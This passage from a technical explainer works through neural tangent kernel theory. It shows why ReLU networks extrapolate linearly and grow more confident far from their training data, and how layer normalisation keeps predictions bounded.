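The term with the probability comes from the first layer's gradients, and the other term, the last-layer kernel, comes from the output layer's gradients.

Both terms depend only on the part of w that lies in the plane through x and x', and the direction of that part is uniform around the circle. A unit is active at x when this direction lies within 90° of x. If x and x' are an angle θ apart, their two half-circles overlap in an arc of π − θ out of 2π, so the probability is (1 − θ/π)/2. Since ⟨x, x'⟩ = |x||x'| cos θ, the first layer contributes

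|x||x'| cos θ (1 − θ/π).

For the output layer, put x at angle 0 and x' at angle θ, and let the planar part of w have length r and angle φ. The product of the two activations is |x||x'| r² cos φ cos(φ − θ) on the overlap, which runs from θ − π/2 to π/2, and zero elsewhere. The mean of r² is 2, because r² is the sum of two squared standard normals. The integral of cos φ cos(φ − θ) over the overlap is ½[(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ]. Multiplying by 2 for the factor in the kernel, by 2 for r² and by 1/(2π) for the uniform angle gives

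|x||x'| [cos θ (1 − θ/π) + (sin θ)/π].

The sum of the two contributions is the kernel that Bietti and Mairal analyse:

K(x, x') = |x||x'| κ(cos θ), with κ(cos θ) = 2cos θ (1 − θ/π) + (sin θ)/π.

| Angle between inputs | First-layer part | Output-layer part | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 30° | 0.722 | 0.881 | 1.603 |
| 60° | 0.333 | 0.609 | 0.942 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| 120° | −0.167 | 0.109 | −0.058 |
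| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two inputs that point in the same direction are therefore very similar under this kernel, however far apart they are. Inputs at right angles still have a similarity of 1/π, about 0.318, because a quarter of all units are active at both.

### Scaling the input scales the prediction

Replacing x by tx, with t positive, multiplies its length by t and leaves every angle unchanged, so K(tx, x') = tK(x, x'). A network whose output starts at zero ends training at f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), where the coefficients α = K⁻¹y depend only on the training data. Therefore

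f(tx) = t f(x).

Such a function is positively homogeneous, and its graph along any ray from the origin is a straight line.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) restates the result for fully connected ReLU networks with any number of layers and no biases. The kernel at x and x' is still |x||x'| times its value at the corresponding unit vectors. This holds at every depth because the kernel is computed recursively, layer by layer. Each step computes a new cosine from the cosine between the two inputs' activations and keeps the two lengths as separate factors, so the lengths don't affect the cosines.

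Predictions also grow linearly along a ray when the network starts from a random function f₀ instead of zero, as real networks do. Training then adds a weighted sum of kernel values to f₀, and that sum is positively homogeneous as before. f₀ is positively homogeneous too, because max(0, tz) = t max(0, z) for t > 0, so any ReLU network without biases has this property, whatever its width or weights. The random start can therefore change the slope along a ray, but the predictions remain linear.

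We do not need the kernel to show that the predictions of a network without biases grow in a straight line, but the kernel gives the slope as an explicit function of the training data. For networks with biases, discussed below, we also use the kernel to show that the growth follows a straight line.

### Two training points

Suppose the training data are the point (1, 0) with label +1 and the point (0, 1) with label −1. Each point has kernel value 2 with itself, and the two are at right angles, so the kernel matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 0.318 off it. The labels are opposite, so the coefficients are too, and fitting the first label requires

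α(2 − 0.318) = 1, which gives α = 0.595.

The prediction at any x is 0.595 times the difference between x's kernel values with the two training inputs. At (t, 0) this is 0.595 × t × (2 − 0.318), which is exactly t. A point at distance t and 30° above the horizontal axis is 30° from one training input and 60° from the other, so its prediction is 0.595 × t × (1.603 − 0.942), or about 0.393t. At 45° the two kernel values are equal, so the prediction is zero at every distance. This direction is one of the ties that the certainty theorem excludes.

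If we treat the prediction as the difference between two logits and apply the sigmoid, confidence rises from 73% at the training point to 99.995% at t = 10 along the horizontal axis. At 30°, confidence at t = 10 is 98%. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula assumes squared error and classifiers are normally trained with cross-entropy.

Predictions also grow in directions where the data provide very little information. At (0, −t) the angles to the training points are 90° and 180°, and the prediction is 0.595 × 0.318t = 0.189t. Far enough below the origin, the network therefore assigns points to the class of (1, 0) with near-total confidence, only because the kernel treats points at 90° as slightly more similar than points at 180°.

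The random start makes such slopes even less reliable. The initial output f₀ of an infinitely wide network has the output-layer part of the kernel as its covariance, so we can use the values in the table to compute how much f₀ still contributes after training. It contributes nothing along the two training rays, because the fit removes it at the training points and homogeneity then removes it from the whole ray. At 30° the slope has a mean of 0.393 and a standard deviation of 0.32 over random starts. About one network in nine therefore has a negative slope there and grows more confident in the other class with distance, although all of them fit both training points perfectly. Averaging many networks would reveal this disagreement.

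With a second hidden layer, the kernel value of a unit vector with itself rises to 3, and the value for two unit vectors at right angles rises to 0.686. The coefficients become ±0.432, and the prediction at (t, 0) is still t.

### Biases, and why counting regions is not enough

Without biases, a network cannot fit the label 1 at both (1, 0) and (2, 0), because homogeneity forces the prediction at (2, 0) to be double that at (1, 0). Biases remove this restriction and are equivalent to appending a constant 1 to each input x and applying the same formulas to (x, 1). They also make the convexity argument fail in the infinite-width limit.

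The number of linear regions grows quickly with width. According to *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), a layer of m random units divides n-dimensional space into about mⁿ/n! regions when m is much larger than n. In the plane, ten units make 56 regions and a thousand make 500,501. Hanin and Rolnick found a similar count in experiments with deeper networks trained to classify digits. In a two-dimensional slice of the input space, the number of regions started near half the square of the number of units and changed little during training. The convexity argument works for any finite number of regions, but the number becomes infinite in the infinite-width limit.

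The distance at which a ray enters its last region is more informative. A unit with bias b and slope s along the ray switches at t = −b/s. If the ray has unit direction, b and s are both standard normal at initialization, so a share arctan(1/T)/π of units switches beyond distance T. For large T, this is roughly 1/(πT). With a thousand units, the expected number of switches is about 32 beyond T = 10 and three beyond T = 100, and it falls below one only past T = 318. With a million units, that distance is 318,000. The distance to the final region in the convexity argument therefore grows in proportion to the width, and in the infinite-width limit no ray reaches a final region.

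The limiting function need not have straight pieces anywhere. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied networks with one input and one hidden layer. In the idealised kernel limit, where only the output weights move, the network minimises a weighted measure of curvature. For a uniform initialisation, its fit is a cubic spline, a chain of cubic curves that join smoothly. When the hidden units move as well, they gather at training points and the fit tends towards straight segments. The shape of the fit therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on its use of ReLUs.

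So why should an infinitely wide network with biases still grow in a straight line? Write g for the homogeneous function that the kernel fits on the enlarged inputs (x, 1). Then

f(tx) = g(tx, 1) = t g(x, 1/t).

As t grows, 1/t tends to zero and the slope f(tx)/t tends to g(x, 0). The appended 1 becomes negligible compared with the input, so the network behaves more and more like one without biases.

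The simplest example has one input and one training point, x = 0 with label 1. The enlarged training point is (0, 1), and working out the angle between it and (x, 1) gives

f(x) = 1 − arctan(|x|)/π + |x|/(2π).

This function dips from 1 at x = 0 to 0.909 at x = 1 and then rises for ever. It is curved at every positive x, yet it closes in on the straight line ½ + |x|/(2π). At x = 10 the function is 2.123 and the line 2.092, and at x = 100 they are 16.419 and 16.415. Nothing in the data suggests growth, since the only label is 1. (The function also has a kink at x = 0, which comes from the roughness of the feature map and has no bearing on the growth.)

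Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved the general statement for networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error in the kernel regime. Along any direction v there is a constant slope β such that

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β

for every step h > 0. The difference is below ε once t exceeds some multiple of 1/ε, which is what a rate of O(1/t) means. Both the slope and the multiple depend on the training data and on the direction.

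Their proof tracks which hidden units are on and which are off. At distance t, the share of units that have yet to reach their final state is of order 1/t, by the calculation above. Units already in their final state contribute a constant slope. Each unit that switches between t and t + h can change the measured slope by an amount of order t/h, because the input is large there. These units make up a share of only about h/(t(t + h)), so their combined effect is of order 1/(t + h) and vanishes as t grows.

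For a fixed, finite training set, the kernel formula implies that the slope approaches its final value even faster. No training input (xᵢ, 1) points in the same direction as (v, 0), so g varies smoothly near (v, 0). As a result, f(tv) equals a straight line plus a remainder of order 1/t, whose slope is of order 1/t². In the one-point example, the slope is 2% below its final value at x = 10 and 0.02% below at x = 100.

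### How straight trained networks are

Finite networks under ordinary training are not in the kernel regime, so the theorem's prediction has to be tested on them by experiment. Xu and colleagues trained more than 2,000 combinations of data set and network, using various learning rates and batch sizes. The networks had two or four layers of 64 to 512 units, and the targets were simple nonlinear functions: quadratics, cosines, square roots and the sum of absolute values. For each trained network, they drew 5,000 random directions. Along each direction, they recorded the output at regular steps from the edge of the training data out to roughly ten times the data's range, then fitted a straight line.

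R², the usual measure of such a fit, is 1 when the points lie exactly on a line. More than 96% of the R² values were above 0.99, although Xu and colleagues write "always" in their main text. So the outputs were almost straight from the edge of the data onward, even though the theorem allows them to straighten only much farther out.

An R² above 0.99 doesn't prove that a function is straight, because a mildly curved one could also score that high. Even the parabola x², sampled evenly between 1 and 11, has an R² of 0.956 against its best straight line. Still, among the targets, only the sum of absolute values is straight along rays, and if the networks had continued the quadratics correctly, most of the R² values in those tasks would have been below 0.99.

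A ReLU network can therefore be right far from its data only if the target is close to linear along each ray. The networks of Xu and colleagues failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of absolute values, which bends only where a coordinate changes sign. Rocha and colleagues illustrate the failure with a network trained on x² between −3 and 3. The parabola's slope at 3 is 6, so beyond that point the network continues roughly along 6x − 9. It predicts about 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and about 63 instead of 144 at x = 12.

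### When growth is the right answer

Growing predictions are an error only when the quantity being predicted does not grow. In the two-point example, the prediction of 10 at (10, 0) is correct if the labels ±1 are measurements of x₁ − x₂, but wrong if they indicate class membership, because the correct value then cannot exceed 1.

The same example shows that a correct slope in one direction doesn't guarantee a correct slope in another. If the true function is x₁ − x₂, its value at (−t, 0) is −t, but the kernel predicts −0.189t. Both training points lie on the edge of the positive quadrant, so there is no training data on the other side of the origin.

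Adding the mirror images of the two points repairs this completely. Let the data be +1 at (1, 0), −1 at (−1, 0), −1 at (0, 1) and +1 at (0, −1). Opposite points have kernel value 0. Each point has the same kernel value with both members of the other pair, whose labels cancel, so every coefficient is simply half the label. The pair on the horizontal axis then contributes, at a point of unit length and angle θ from that axis,

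½[κ(cos θ) − κ(cos(180° − θ))] = cos θ.

The sine terms cancel, and the two terms containing 1 − θ/π and θ/π add up to a cosine, which is the first coordinate, x₁. The other pair contributes −x₂ in the same way, so the infinitely wide network trained on these four examples predicts x₁ − x₂ everywhere.

This cancellation works in any number of dimensions. Xu and colleagues proved in a different way that 2d training points, namely d perpendicular vectors and their negatives, are enough for the kernel to recover any linear function of d inputs exactly. They also tested this on 100 randomly rotated training sets of this kind, and the test error was zero up to rounding.

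The only odd functions that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases can represent are linear, and its kernel has the same restriction. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the difference f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x for any such network. Bietti and Mairal derive the restriction from the kernel's eigenvalues on the sphere, which are zero for every odd degree above one. The restriction is partly why the network extrapolates a linear target so well, and it is also why the network would fail on x₁³. Bietti and Mairal note that adding biases may remove it.

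Biases also make the extrapolation inexact. Suppose a network has one input, the target is y = x, and the training points are at x = −1 and x = 1. Appending the constant 1 turns these points into (−1, 1) and (1, 1). They are at right angles, as in the two-point example, so the same arithmetic applies after a rotation. The fitted function passes through both points, but its slope far to the right is 0.595 instead of 1, and at x = 10 it predicts 6.43 instead of 10.

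Choosing points in exact opposite pairs is artificial, so Xu and colleagues also proved a version for random samples. The samples must come from a distribution that covers every direction from the origin, such as a cube with the origin inside it. As the number of samples grows, the kernel's prediction converges to the linear target everywhere. The condition on the distribution makes most sense for networks without biases, because once a constant 1 is appended to each input, inputs of bounded size cannot point in every direction of the enlarged space.

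Xu and colleagues' experiments with finite networks are consistent with the theory that extrapolation depends on which directions the training data covers. Networks extrapolated linear targets well when the training data surrounded the origin. The error was much larger when the experimenters kept some coordinates positive or negative throughout training, or fixed one of them at 0.1. Ordinary linear regression needs only d linearly independent points to determine a linear function of d inputs. A ReLU network can have a different slope in each direction, so it needs data about each one. Xu and colleagues connect this with spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts in a collection of photographs, the training data lacks some combinations of features, and the network may extrapolate badly to those combinations.

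When a target isn't linear, one can sometimes rearrange the problem so that the ReLU network only has to learn a linear part. Xu and colleagues tested this by training a network that passes messages between bodies to predict their motion under gravity, giving it the same information in two forms. The network failed on masses and distances outside the training range when it used the original inputs, but extrapolated well when the inputs included a suitable nonlinear transformation of the originals, which someone who knows the physics has to supply.

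### Near the origin, with all the data far away

With biases, the kernel depends on where the origin lies, because the same 1 is appended to every input. Moving the test point away from the data therefore differs from moving the data away from the test point. In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kim (2025) moves all training inputs to infinity in one direction while the test point stays near the origin, and finds that the prediction near the origin keeps a quadratic term.

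A single training point is enough to see it. Let the target be −x and the training point x = −T, with label T. As T grows, the prediction tends to

f(x) = 1/(2π) − x/2 + x arctan(x)/π.

Close to the origin, arctan(x) is about x, so the last term is about x²/π and the function curves upwards. It curves because many units switch on or off there, since b + sx changes sign near the origin for units with a small bias. Far to the right, almost all of them have already switched and the curve flattens out to a slope of zero, where the target has a slope of −1. Far to the left, towards the training point, the slope tends to the correct −1. The ray theorem of Xu and colleagues therefore still holds, and the function is roughly quadratic only in the region in between.

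According to Kim's proof, every derivative above the second vanishes, which would make the function exactly quadratic. The one-point formula contradicts this, because the next term in its expansion is −x⁴/(3π). At x = 0.1 that term is 0.3% of the quadratic one, but at x = 1 the quadratic approximation gives 0.318 for a part of the formula whose true value is 0.25. It is safe to say only that the leading departure from a straight line near the origin is quadratic. Training data rarely lie far from the origin in practice, because users normally shift and rescale their inputs so that the data surround it, but raw calendar years could be an exception.

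### What a network can represent and what training finds

The convexity argument for linear growth applies to any finite ReLU network, whatever its weights, but shows only that a final slope exists. The kernel argument requires extreme width, squared error and lazy training, but it gives the slope, computed from the training data, and the rate at which the network approaches it. Xu and colleagues stress that their results do not follow from the finite number of regions. The convexity argument does not constrain the network's predictions between the edge of the data and the start of the last region.

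The two accounts agree on linear growth, but gradient descent can find a much worse fit than the best one an architecture can represent. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with ReLU networks of eight widths and compared each network's largest error with the smallest error that any function with the same number of straight pieces could achieve. The trained networks' errors were between 1.3 and 14.9 times that minimum, even though the architecture could represent better fits.

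Rocha and colleagues set two conditions for extrapolation. First, the network must be able to represent the target, so for a ReLU network the target must consist of finitely many linear pieces. Second, the training data must be enough to distinguish the target from other such functions, so every bend of the target must lie inside the training region. The absolute value |x| meets both conditions if the data include its corner at zero, and a ReLU network trained on such data extrapolates it with almost no error. A sawtooth with fifty teeth meets only the first condition if the data cover just three of them.

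The kernel calculations suggest that even these two conditions are not quite enough. The target y = x has no bends, and any ReLU network can represent it. Yet the infinitely wide network with biases, trained on the points −1 and 1, predicted 6.43 at x = 10 instead of 10. Many functions pass through those two points. Training produces the one with the smallest norm, and this determines the slope far from the data.

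## Whether the kernel account covers real classifiers

The kernel formula for a wide ReLU network's slopes assumes training with squared error. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy with hard labels, where the target probability is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Unlike squared error, this loss has no best value for each output at which training can stop, so the proof that the kernel stays constant no longer works.

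### Why the logits keep growing

For two classes, let z be the difference between the logits and let the label y be +1 or −1. The cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−yz)), which decreases toward zero as yz grows but never reaches it. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling its logits lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it.

Very wide networks with biases can always reach this situation. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) proved in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* that the limiting kernel of a ReLU network with biases is strictly positive definite, which means it can fit any labels on any finite set of distinct inputs.

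Write τ for training time, since t already stands for distance along a ray. Under gradient descent in continuous time, the output changes at the rate

df(x)/dτ = Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) yᵢuᵢ, with uᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢf(xᵢ))).

The factor uᵢ is the probability the network gives to the wrong class at xᵢ. With squared error, the factor is instead yᵢ − f(xᵢ), which is zero when the fit is exact. But uᵢ is positive at every finite logit, so training never stops.

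The earlier example with label +1 at (1, 0) and label −1 at (0, 1) shows how slow the growth is. Suppose the network starts at zero and its kernel stays fixed. Each training point has kernel value 2 with itself and 0.318 with the other, so the logit z at (1, 0) obeys dz/dτ = 1.682/(1 + exp(z)). The solution satisfies

z + exp(z) = 1 + 1.682τ.

The logit is 2.7 at training time τ = 10, 7.4 at τ = 1,000, and 14.3 at τ = 1,000,000. It grows by about 2.3 with every tenfold increase in τ.

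### What this does to the kernel

The one-weight model f(w) = α(w² − 1), which illustrated lazy training, also shows why unlimited logits are a problem. Its tangent kernel is the square of its derivative, which is (1 + f/α) times its starting value at w = 1. With α = 100 and a squared-error target of 1, the kernel changes by 1% and then stops changing. With cross-entropy, the logit keeps growing, and the kernel has changed by 10% when the logit reaches 10 and doubled when it reaches 100. A larger α delays this change but doesn't prevent it.

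Yu and colleagues proved that in fully connected and residual ReLU networks of any finite width, the kernel's distance from its infinite-width limit exceeds a bound at some point in training, and this bound does not depend on the width. Their proof is by contradiction and uses the result that the weights diverge if the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training inputs stays above a positive constant.

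The order of the limits matters. Earlier studies fixed the training time and let the width grow, and the kernel description can still be accurate in that case. Real training stops after a finite time, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the kernel describes the network poorly at that point.

How far the weights have moved by then depends on the data. In the linear approximation, the smallest movement that gives two training inputs the logits z and −z has length 1.09z if the inputs are at right angles and 18.5z if they are 1° apart. A few similar images with different labels can therefore drive a network out of the lazy regime much sooner than the slow logarithmic growth suggests.

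### Two ways to keep the kernel constant

Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, showed that a wide network can stay in the lazy regime under cross-entropy if its training has a finite optimum. One way to ensure this is to penalise movement of the weights away from their starting values, by minimising

cross-entropy + ½β‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where β is positive. This works even with hard labels.

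The proof uses the curvature of the penalised loss, which has three parts. The network's nonlinearity in its weights contributes a part that may be negative but shrinks roughly like 1/√n as the width n grows. The convexity of cross-entropy contributes a part that is never negative, and the penalty contributes β. In a wide enough network the curvature is therefore at least β/2 in every direction, which makes the gradient decay exponentially. The weights then move only a bounded distance, with a bound that does not grow with the width. Within a ball of fixed radius the kernel becomes constant as n grows, so the network and its linear approximation agree at every input and every training time, up to an error of order (log n)^c/√n for some constant c.

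The other way needs no penalty, but the targets must give every class a positive probability, as in label smoothing, where the correct class might get 90% instead of 100%. The logits that minimize the loss are then finite. However, the width that the proof requires grows in inverse proportion to ½exp(−K₀/p), where K₀ bounds the total loss at the start and p is the smallest target probability. For one training example with two classes, p = 0.1 and an initial logit of zero, this constant is about 0.0005. For ten such examples, it is about 4 × 10⁻³¹. This is a worst-case bound, so narrower networks may well behave as the proof describes.

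Ordinary weight decay does not satisfy the first condition, so the theorem does not cover it. Weight decay penalises ‖θ‖², which pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards θ₀. Plenk and colleagues note that in the infinite-width limit this penalty eventually drives the network's output to zero everywhere.

The theorem also applies to the logits, not the probabilities. If we treat the softmax as the network's last layer, the tangent kernel changes during training even in very wide networks. Plenk and colleagues avoid this by treating the softmax as part of the loss. In a test with one input and three classes, the kernel of the logits stayed constant while the kernel of the probabilities changed.

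Their main experiment used a four-layer network that classified MNIST digits as odd or even, and tracked the kernel value Θ(x, x) at three inputs. With hard labels and no penalty, these values diverged. With label smoothing, they settled, but only after moving noticeably from their initial values. With β = 0.01, they hardly moved, even at a relatively low width. Three diagonal values are limited evidence about a whole kernel, and the experiment did not measure confidence far from the data.

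### The form of the solution

With the penalty, the linearised network ends training with the logits

f_c(x) = f₀,c(x) + (1/β) Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(p_ic − q_ic),

where f₀ is the random initial function, p_ic is the target probability of class c for example i, and q_ic is the probability that the trained network gives it. Each training example contributes in proportion to the error that remains on it. The q_ic depend on the logits, so one first has to solve the equation at the training points. After that, the formula gives the logits anywhere.

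In the two-point example with f₀ = 0, the equation is z(1 + exp(z)) = 1.682/β. For β = 0.01 the solution is z = 3.77, so the network assigns the correct class a probability of 97.8%. Dividing the remaining error of 0.0224 by β and multiplying by 1.682 gives 3.77 again.

With softened labels and no penalty, training ends when the predicted probabilities equal their targets. For two classes, the final logit at a training point is therefore log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the target probability. A 90% label, for example, gives a logit of log 9, or 2.20. The solution is the same kernel regression as in the squared-error case, with these logits as targets.

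One can also use the formula to sample trained networks without training any, by drawing f₀ from its Gaussian process and solving for the logits. In the three-class test, the spread of these sampled predictions closely matched the spread among wide networks that Plenk and colleagues trained from different initializations.

After rescaling, the solution with hard labels and the penalty is also the most probable function under a Gaussian process with covariance Θ. But it is a single function, and its softmax doesn't account for how uncertain its slopes are.

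### What follows for confidence along a ray

Plenk and colleagues restrict their inputs to a bounded set, so they do not address confidence far from the data, but it can be derived from their formula and homogeneity. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling an input x by t > 0 scales the kernel and the initial function by t, and therefore every logit in the formula. As t grows, the probability of the top class tends to 1 unless another class ties with it, as in the theorem for finite networks. If r classes tie for first place, the probability of each tends to 1/r. With two classes, confidence reaches 99% at t = 4.6/|z(x)|, where z(x) is the difference between the logits at x. With biases, the probability of the class whose logit has the largest limiting slope tends to 1, unless another class ties with it.

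The penalty and the softened labels change the slopes but not the linear growth. The table shows the results for the two-point example along the ray through (1, 0), with a zero start and a fixed kernel.

| Training | Logit at t = 1 | Confidence at t = 1, 2 and 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, targets ±1 | 1.00 | 73.1 / 88.1 / 99.3 |
| Cross-entropy, hard labels, β = 1 | 0.60 | 64.5 / 76.7 / 95.2 |
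| Cross-entropy, hard labels, β = 0.01 | 3.77 | 97.8 / 99.95 / over 99.99 |
| Cross-entropy, 90% labels, no penalty | 2.20 | 90.0 / 98.8 / 99.998 |
| Cross-entropy, hard labels, no penalty, stopped at τ = 1,000 | 7.42 | 99.94 / over 99.99 / over 99.99 |

The row for softened labels is the most informative. The network exactly matches targets that never exceed 90%, yet its confidence is 98.8% at twice the distance of the training point. A very large β would not help either, because the training examples would then contribute almost nothing and the slopes of the random initial function would remain.

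The theorem of Plenk and colleagues assumes an activation function with a continuous second derivative, which the ReLU lacks because it has a kink at zero. A smoother function can't replace it, since the derivation relies on positive homogeneity and the only positively homogeneous activations that are smooth at zero are linear. The derivation is exact for the linearised ReLU network, but applying it to a trained one requires extending the theorem to ReLUs. The theorem also covers only a bounded set of inputs, but this is less of an obstacle. Without biases, the network and its linearised version are both positively homogeneous, so if their outputs differ by at most ε at unit distance from the origin, their slopes differ by at most ε along every ray from it.

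### How closely finite networks follow the kernel

Even where the infinite-width theory applies, it may require networks too wide to be practical. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested two conditions that hold in the kernel regime and guarantee fast training with natural gradient descent. One requires the kernel matrix to be invertible at the start of training. The other requires the paper's measure of change in the network's gradients to be at most ½ while the weights stay within a certain distance of their starting values.

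They began with a case that should favour the theory: a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on 16 points with squared error. The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix rose sharply at a width of around 500, so the invertibility condition was easy to meet. But the measure of gradient change was still above the limit of ½ at a width of ten million. In theory, the change shrinks only as m^(−1/6), where m is the width, so halving it requires a network 64 times as wide. Networks with three and five layers also stayed well above the limit. For a convolutional network trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the measure was many orders of magnitude too large, and it grew with more training data.

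This test is stricter than checking whether the kernel predicts a network's outputs. Wenger and colleagues changed the weights in random directions, whereas training moves them along one path. A network can also violate a sufficient condition for fast training and still train well. But the researchers also compared predictions directly, and a regression network with three layers of 128 units gave predictions very different from those of its infinite-width limit. Making the network ten times wider reduced the difference only slightly.

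A separate difficulty is that, as layers are added, the kernel values for different angles approach each other until the kernel no longer distinguishes between inputs outside the training set. With one hidden layer, the kernel value between two unit vectors, divided by the value of a vector with itself, is 0.471 at 60° and 0.159 at 90°. With two hidden layers, it is 0.450 and 0.229. St-Arnaud and colleagues show that, for squared error, increasing the depth and the stopping time suitably with the size of the dataset can avoid this collapse.

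They also question the usual statement that nothing inside a lazy network changes. In their experiments, each hidden unit's activation changed less as the width m grew, but the combined change across the last hidden layer did not vanish. This is plausible because m changes of size 1/√m form a vector of length 1. The layer's activation vector has a length of order √m, however, so the change becomes a smaller fraction of it as the width grows. Such a change is compatible with a constant kernel and is much weaker than the reorganisation usually called feature learning.

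Training changes the tangent kernels of image classifiers. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) computed the tangent kernels of small convolutional ReLU networks before and after training with cross-entropy, using ten images from each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They normalised the kernel so that every image had similarity 1 with itself. Before training, images from different classes were often as similar as images from the same class, but after training, similarity was high within classes and close to zero between them. A kernel fixed at initialisation does not contain this information about the labels.

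### What survives when the kernel moves

The theorem that a finite ReLU network's confidence tends to certainty along almost every ray holds regardless of how the network got its weights, so it requires no assumptions about lazy training or the loss.

Linear growth also survives in more general theories of training. Guo and colleagues start from a formula that Pedro Domingos published in 2020, which expresses a trained network through a kernel that is free to move:

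f(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ K_τ(x, xₙ) ℓ′ₙ(τ) dτ.

Here K_τ is the tangent kernel at training time τ, N is the number of training examples, and ℓ′ₙ is the derivative of the loss on example n with respect to the output. If K_τ never changes, it comes out of the integral and leaves an ordinary kernel method. If it does change, a ReLU network without biases still satisfies K_τ(tx, xₙ) = tK_τ(x, xₙ) at every moment, so every training example's contribution still grows in proportion to t. (Guo and colleagues extend the formula to stochastic training, but those versions exclude ReLUs.)

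The output of an infinitely wide network also grows linearly as the input is scaled up when the network learns features. In the mean-field limit, the network is an average of a·max(0, ⟨w, x⟩) over a distribution of units. Huang and Deng illustrate this limit with a target function built from two directions. During training, the units move far from their starting points and line up with those directions, whereas under the NTK scaling they stay close to their starting points. The average is positively homogeneous whatever the distribution, so multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, even after the units have moved.

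Feature learning changes the slopes, which in turn changes the winning class and the distance at which confidence passes 99%. The formulas that derive these from a fixed kernel may therefore not hold for an ordinary classifier. This includes the result that a few well-placed training points determine a linear target.

The moving kernel gives some information about unfamiliar inputs, but little about how far they are from the training data. When Guo and colleagues gave a digit classifier the letters M, N, U, V and A, the letters' normalised similarities to the digits were uniformly low. But in a network without biases, multiplying a digit's pixel values by a thousand leaves all its normalised similarities unchanged, so this measure cannot detect the rescaling.

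Some of a finite network's slope may come only from its starting values, not from the data. Guo and colleagues trained a network with six hidden units to fit y = 2x + 1 on inputs from 0 to 1.98. In one version, they set the starting values of one unit so that it switched on only above x = 2. It was never active during training, so it received no gradient and kept those values. Above x = 2, it adds a(x − 2) to the prediction, where a is its output weight. If a were 0.5, the unit would add 5 at x = 12, where the correct answer is 25. Further training on the same data would not change this.

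## How one layer normalisation keeps predictions bounded

Neither the choice of loss nor feature learning removes the linear growth, so stopping it requires a change to the architecture. Adding one layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to mean zero and unit variance for each input, can be enough. Ziomek and colleagues proved this for infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained with squared error. Their theorems concern the expected output, which is the average over random initialisations. One layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every training set, whereas some training sets make it unbounded in a network without normalisation.

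### Training sets that make predictions grow

A single training point x₁ with a nonzero label y shows the growth, provided x₁ is not zero. Kernel regression then predicts

f(tx₁) = y · K(tx₁, x₁) / K(x₁, x₁).

In a ReLU network without biases, the prediction at tx₁ is exactly ty. With biases, K(tx₁, x₁) approaches a straight line with positive slope as t grows, so the prediction still grows without limit.

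The proof by Ziomek and colleagues uses training inputs that all lie less than 90° apart. It covers any activation that is positively homogeneous of some degree n above ½. When the input is scaled by t, the prediction of a network with L hidden layers grows like t^(n^L). This is t for a ReLU (n = 1) and t⁴ for a squared ReLU (n = 2) with two hidden layers.

They also write that the kernel's RKHS contains only functions that grow without bound, which is too strong. For a network with one input, biases and three training points, the slopes far to the left and far to the right are two linear functions of the three kernel coefficients, so some nonzero choice of coefficients makes both slopes zero. Some labels do produce such a choice, though they are exceptional.

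### What the operation does to one layer

For a layer with d activations z₁, …, z_d, layer normalisation computes

(z_j − μ)/σ,

where μ is the mean of the d activations and σ their standard deviation. The activations (1, 2, 3) become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and so do (100, 200, 300). In practice, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) sets out, the operation also adds a small constant ε to σ² to avoid dividing by zero, and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned shift.

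Layer normalisation of a vector with d entries keeps every entry within √(d − 1) in size before the gain and shift, however large the input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) derives this limit from the facts that the normalised entries sum to zero and their squares sum to d. If one entry is z, the other d − 1 entries sum to −z, so their squares sum to at least z²/(d − 1). Therefore z² + z²/(d − 1) ≤ d, which rearranges to z² ≤ d − 1. For a layer of 128 units, the limit is about 11.3.

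Any finite network whose whole signal passes through a layer normalisation therefore has a bounded output. But this bound depends on the weights after the normalisation, and nothing so far limits their size. The kernel theorem adds a bound that depends only on the architecture and the training set.

### Why the kernel stops growing

The normalisation sits between the first linear layer and its ReLU, and a constant 1 appended to the input represents the biases. At an input x, the values entering the normalisation are independent and normal, with mean zero and variance s² = |x|² + 1. In a very wide layer, their average is close to 0 and their standard deviation is close to s, so normalising them amounts to dividing by s. The results are standard normal whatever the length of x. Later layers can relate two inputs x and x' only through the correlation between their normalised values, which is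 the cosine of the angle between (x, 1) and (x', 1).

K(x, x) is the squared length of the network's gradient with respect to its weights, so it is a sum with one term per layer. Layers after the normalisation receive activations of fixed typical size, and their terms are constant. For the layer before it, the gradient is the product of the input (x, 1), which has length s, and the signal propagated back from the output. That signal passes through the normalisation, whose derivative contains a factor of 1/s that cancels the length of the input.

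With one hidden layer the result is the earlier kernel with the lengths removed,

K(x, x') = κ(cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the enlarged inputs. K(x, x) is then 2 at every input.

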